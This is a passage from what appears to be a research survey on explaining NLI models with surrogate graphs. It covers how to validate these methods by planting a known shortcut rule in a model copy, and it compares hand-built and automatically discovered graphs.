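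To test a phrase network, a researcher could train a copy of an open model to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "outdoors", and otherwise to give the original model's label. The word suits this test because SNLI hypotheses that contain it are usually labeled entailment, so the surrogate could not learn the planted rule from the gold labels. Before testing the surrogate, the researcher should add the word to some hypotheses and remove it from others to confirm that the copy learned the rule.

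A phrase network fitted to this copy could reproduce the labels and still fail the test. Because one conflicting pair of phrases is enough for a contradiction, the network could learn that every location conflicts with "outdoors". For the two dogs running through a field, it would then attribute the label to a conflict between "field" and "outdoors", although the copy ignored the field. A direct arrow from the hypothesis's words to the label would let the surrogate represent the real rule. Both versions could fit the labels equally well, so the fitting would also have to favor one direct arrow over many phrase relations.

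Label agreement is a poor measure of success in this test. If "outdoors" appears in 2% of hypotheses, a surrogate that completely misses the planted rule loses at most two percentage points of agreement. The researcher should instead check whether the surrogate's explanations mention the rule, and whether its label for these hypotheses stays the same when the premise changes. It would also be useful to plant a rule that the slots cannot express, such as "neutral" for every hypothesis of more than ten words. The surrogate should fail on long hypotheses, and someone who does not know the rule could try to find out why.

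Researchers should also fit the same surrogate to the unmodified model to see how often it indicates a shortcut that nobody planted. Freedman and Toni ran a similar control by replacing a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border. Their surrogate ranked the irrelevant attribute as the most important in only 1–2% of cases.

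Planted rules are probably easier to find than natural ones, which may be weaker and mixed with other influences. The researcher could therefore plant the rule at several strengths, for example in all, half or a tenth of the relevant training items. Phrase comparison itself is much harder to plant. A model trained on labels from the combining rules would produce labels that follow those rules, but it might do so without comparing phrases.

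### Building a graph by hand or discovering one

The table compares the designs, including the two from earlier sections that researchers have tried on NLI.

| Design | Source of the variables | Source of the structure | What fitting determines | Main check | Tried on NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase network | researchers | researchers | probabilities of phrase relations | labels and explanations | yes |
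| Rules over atoms | a language model | researchers | nothing | labels | yes |
| Concept graph | target model | algorithm | arrows and weights | prediction from the graph's concepts | no |
| Prototypes | clustering | researchers | prototypes and weights | labels and effects of removing sentences | no |
| Word rules | local explanations | algorithm | decision tree | labels | no |
| Weighted sum | researchers | researchers | weights | choices and effects of removing attributes | no |
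| Debate among hidden states | researchers | researchers | nothing | labels | no |

Researchers can use a hand-built graph to test a stated idea, but they usually have to redesign it for each new task. Braun and Kunz's slots for clothing and location suit photo captions but would be of little use for legal contracts. A hand-built graph also cannot reveal an influence its designers never thought of.

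A discovered graph needs less design and may reveal such influences, but its variables can be hard to interpret. For film reviews, Gemini-2-Flash produced the concepts enjoyment, fulfilment, execution, sincerity and focus. It is unclear what "focus" covers, or how to edit a review to change only its focus. The concepts also differed between models, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues note that grouping the texts into different batches could have produced different ones. On the diagnosis task, however, the models' concepts included the symptoms that the dataset's creators had built into the texts. This shows that the method can recover how the texts were made, which is easier than recovering how a model processes them.

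The graph's arrows are also uncertain, because several graphs can fit the same data equally well. With more edited texts, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen eventually stopped changing, but those for GPT-OSS did not fully settle. A stable graph can still be wrong if the model makes the same errors every time it marks its own concepts.

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between methods that extract rules and methods that study a model's neurons. Extracted rules usually have no link to the model's internals, while work on neurons often depends on hand-crafted hypotheses and resource-intensive interventions. The paper's method, MechaRule, is meant to link extracted rules to neurons.

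For NLI, a hand-built graph is the better choice when researchers already have a specific idea to test, as Braun and Kunz did. Otherwise, researchers could use a discovered graph or word rules to suggest an idea, then test it on sentence pairs not used in the discovery. For example, if the rules suggest that "sleeping" leads to "contradiction" whatever the premise, researchers could change the premises of new pairs and see whether the label stays the same.
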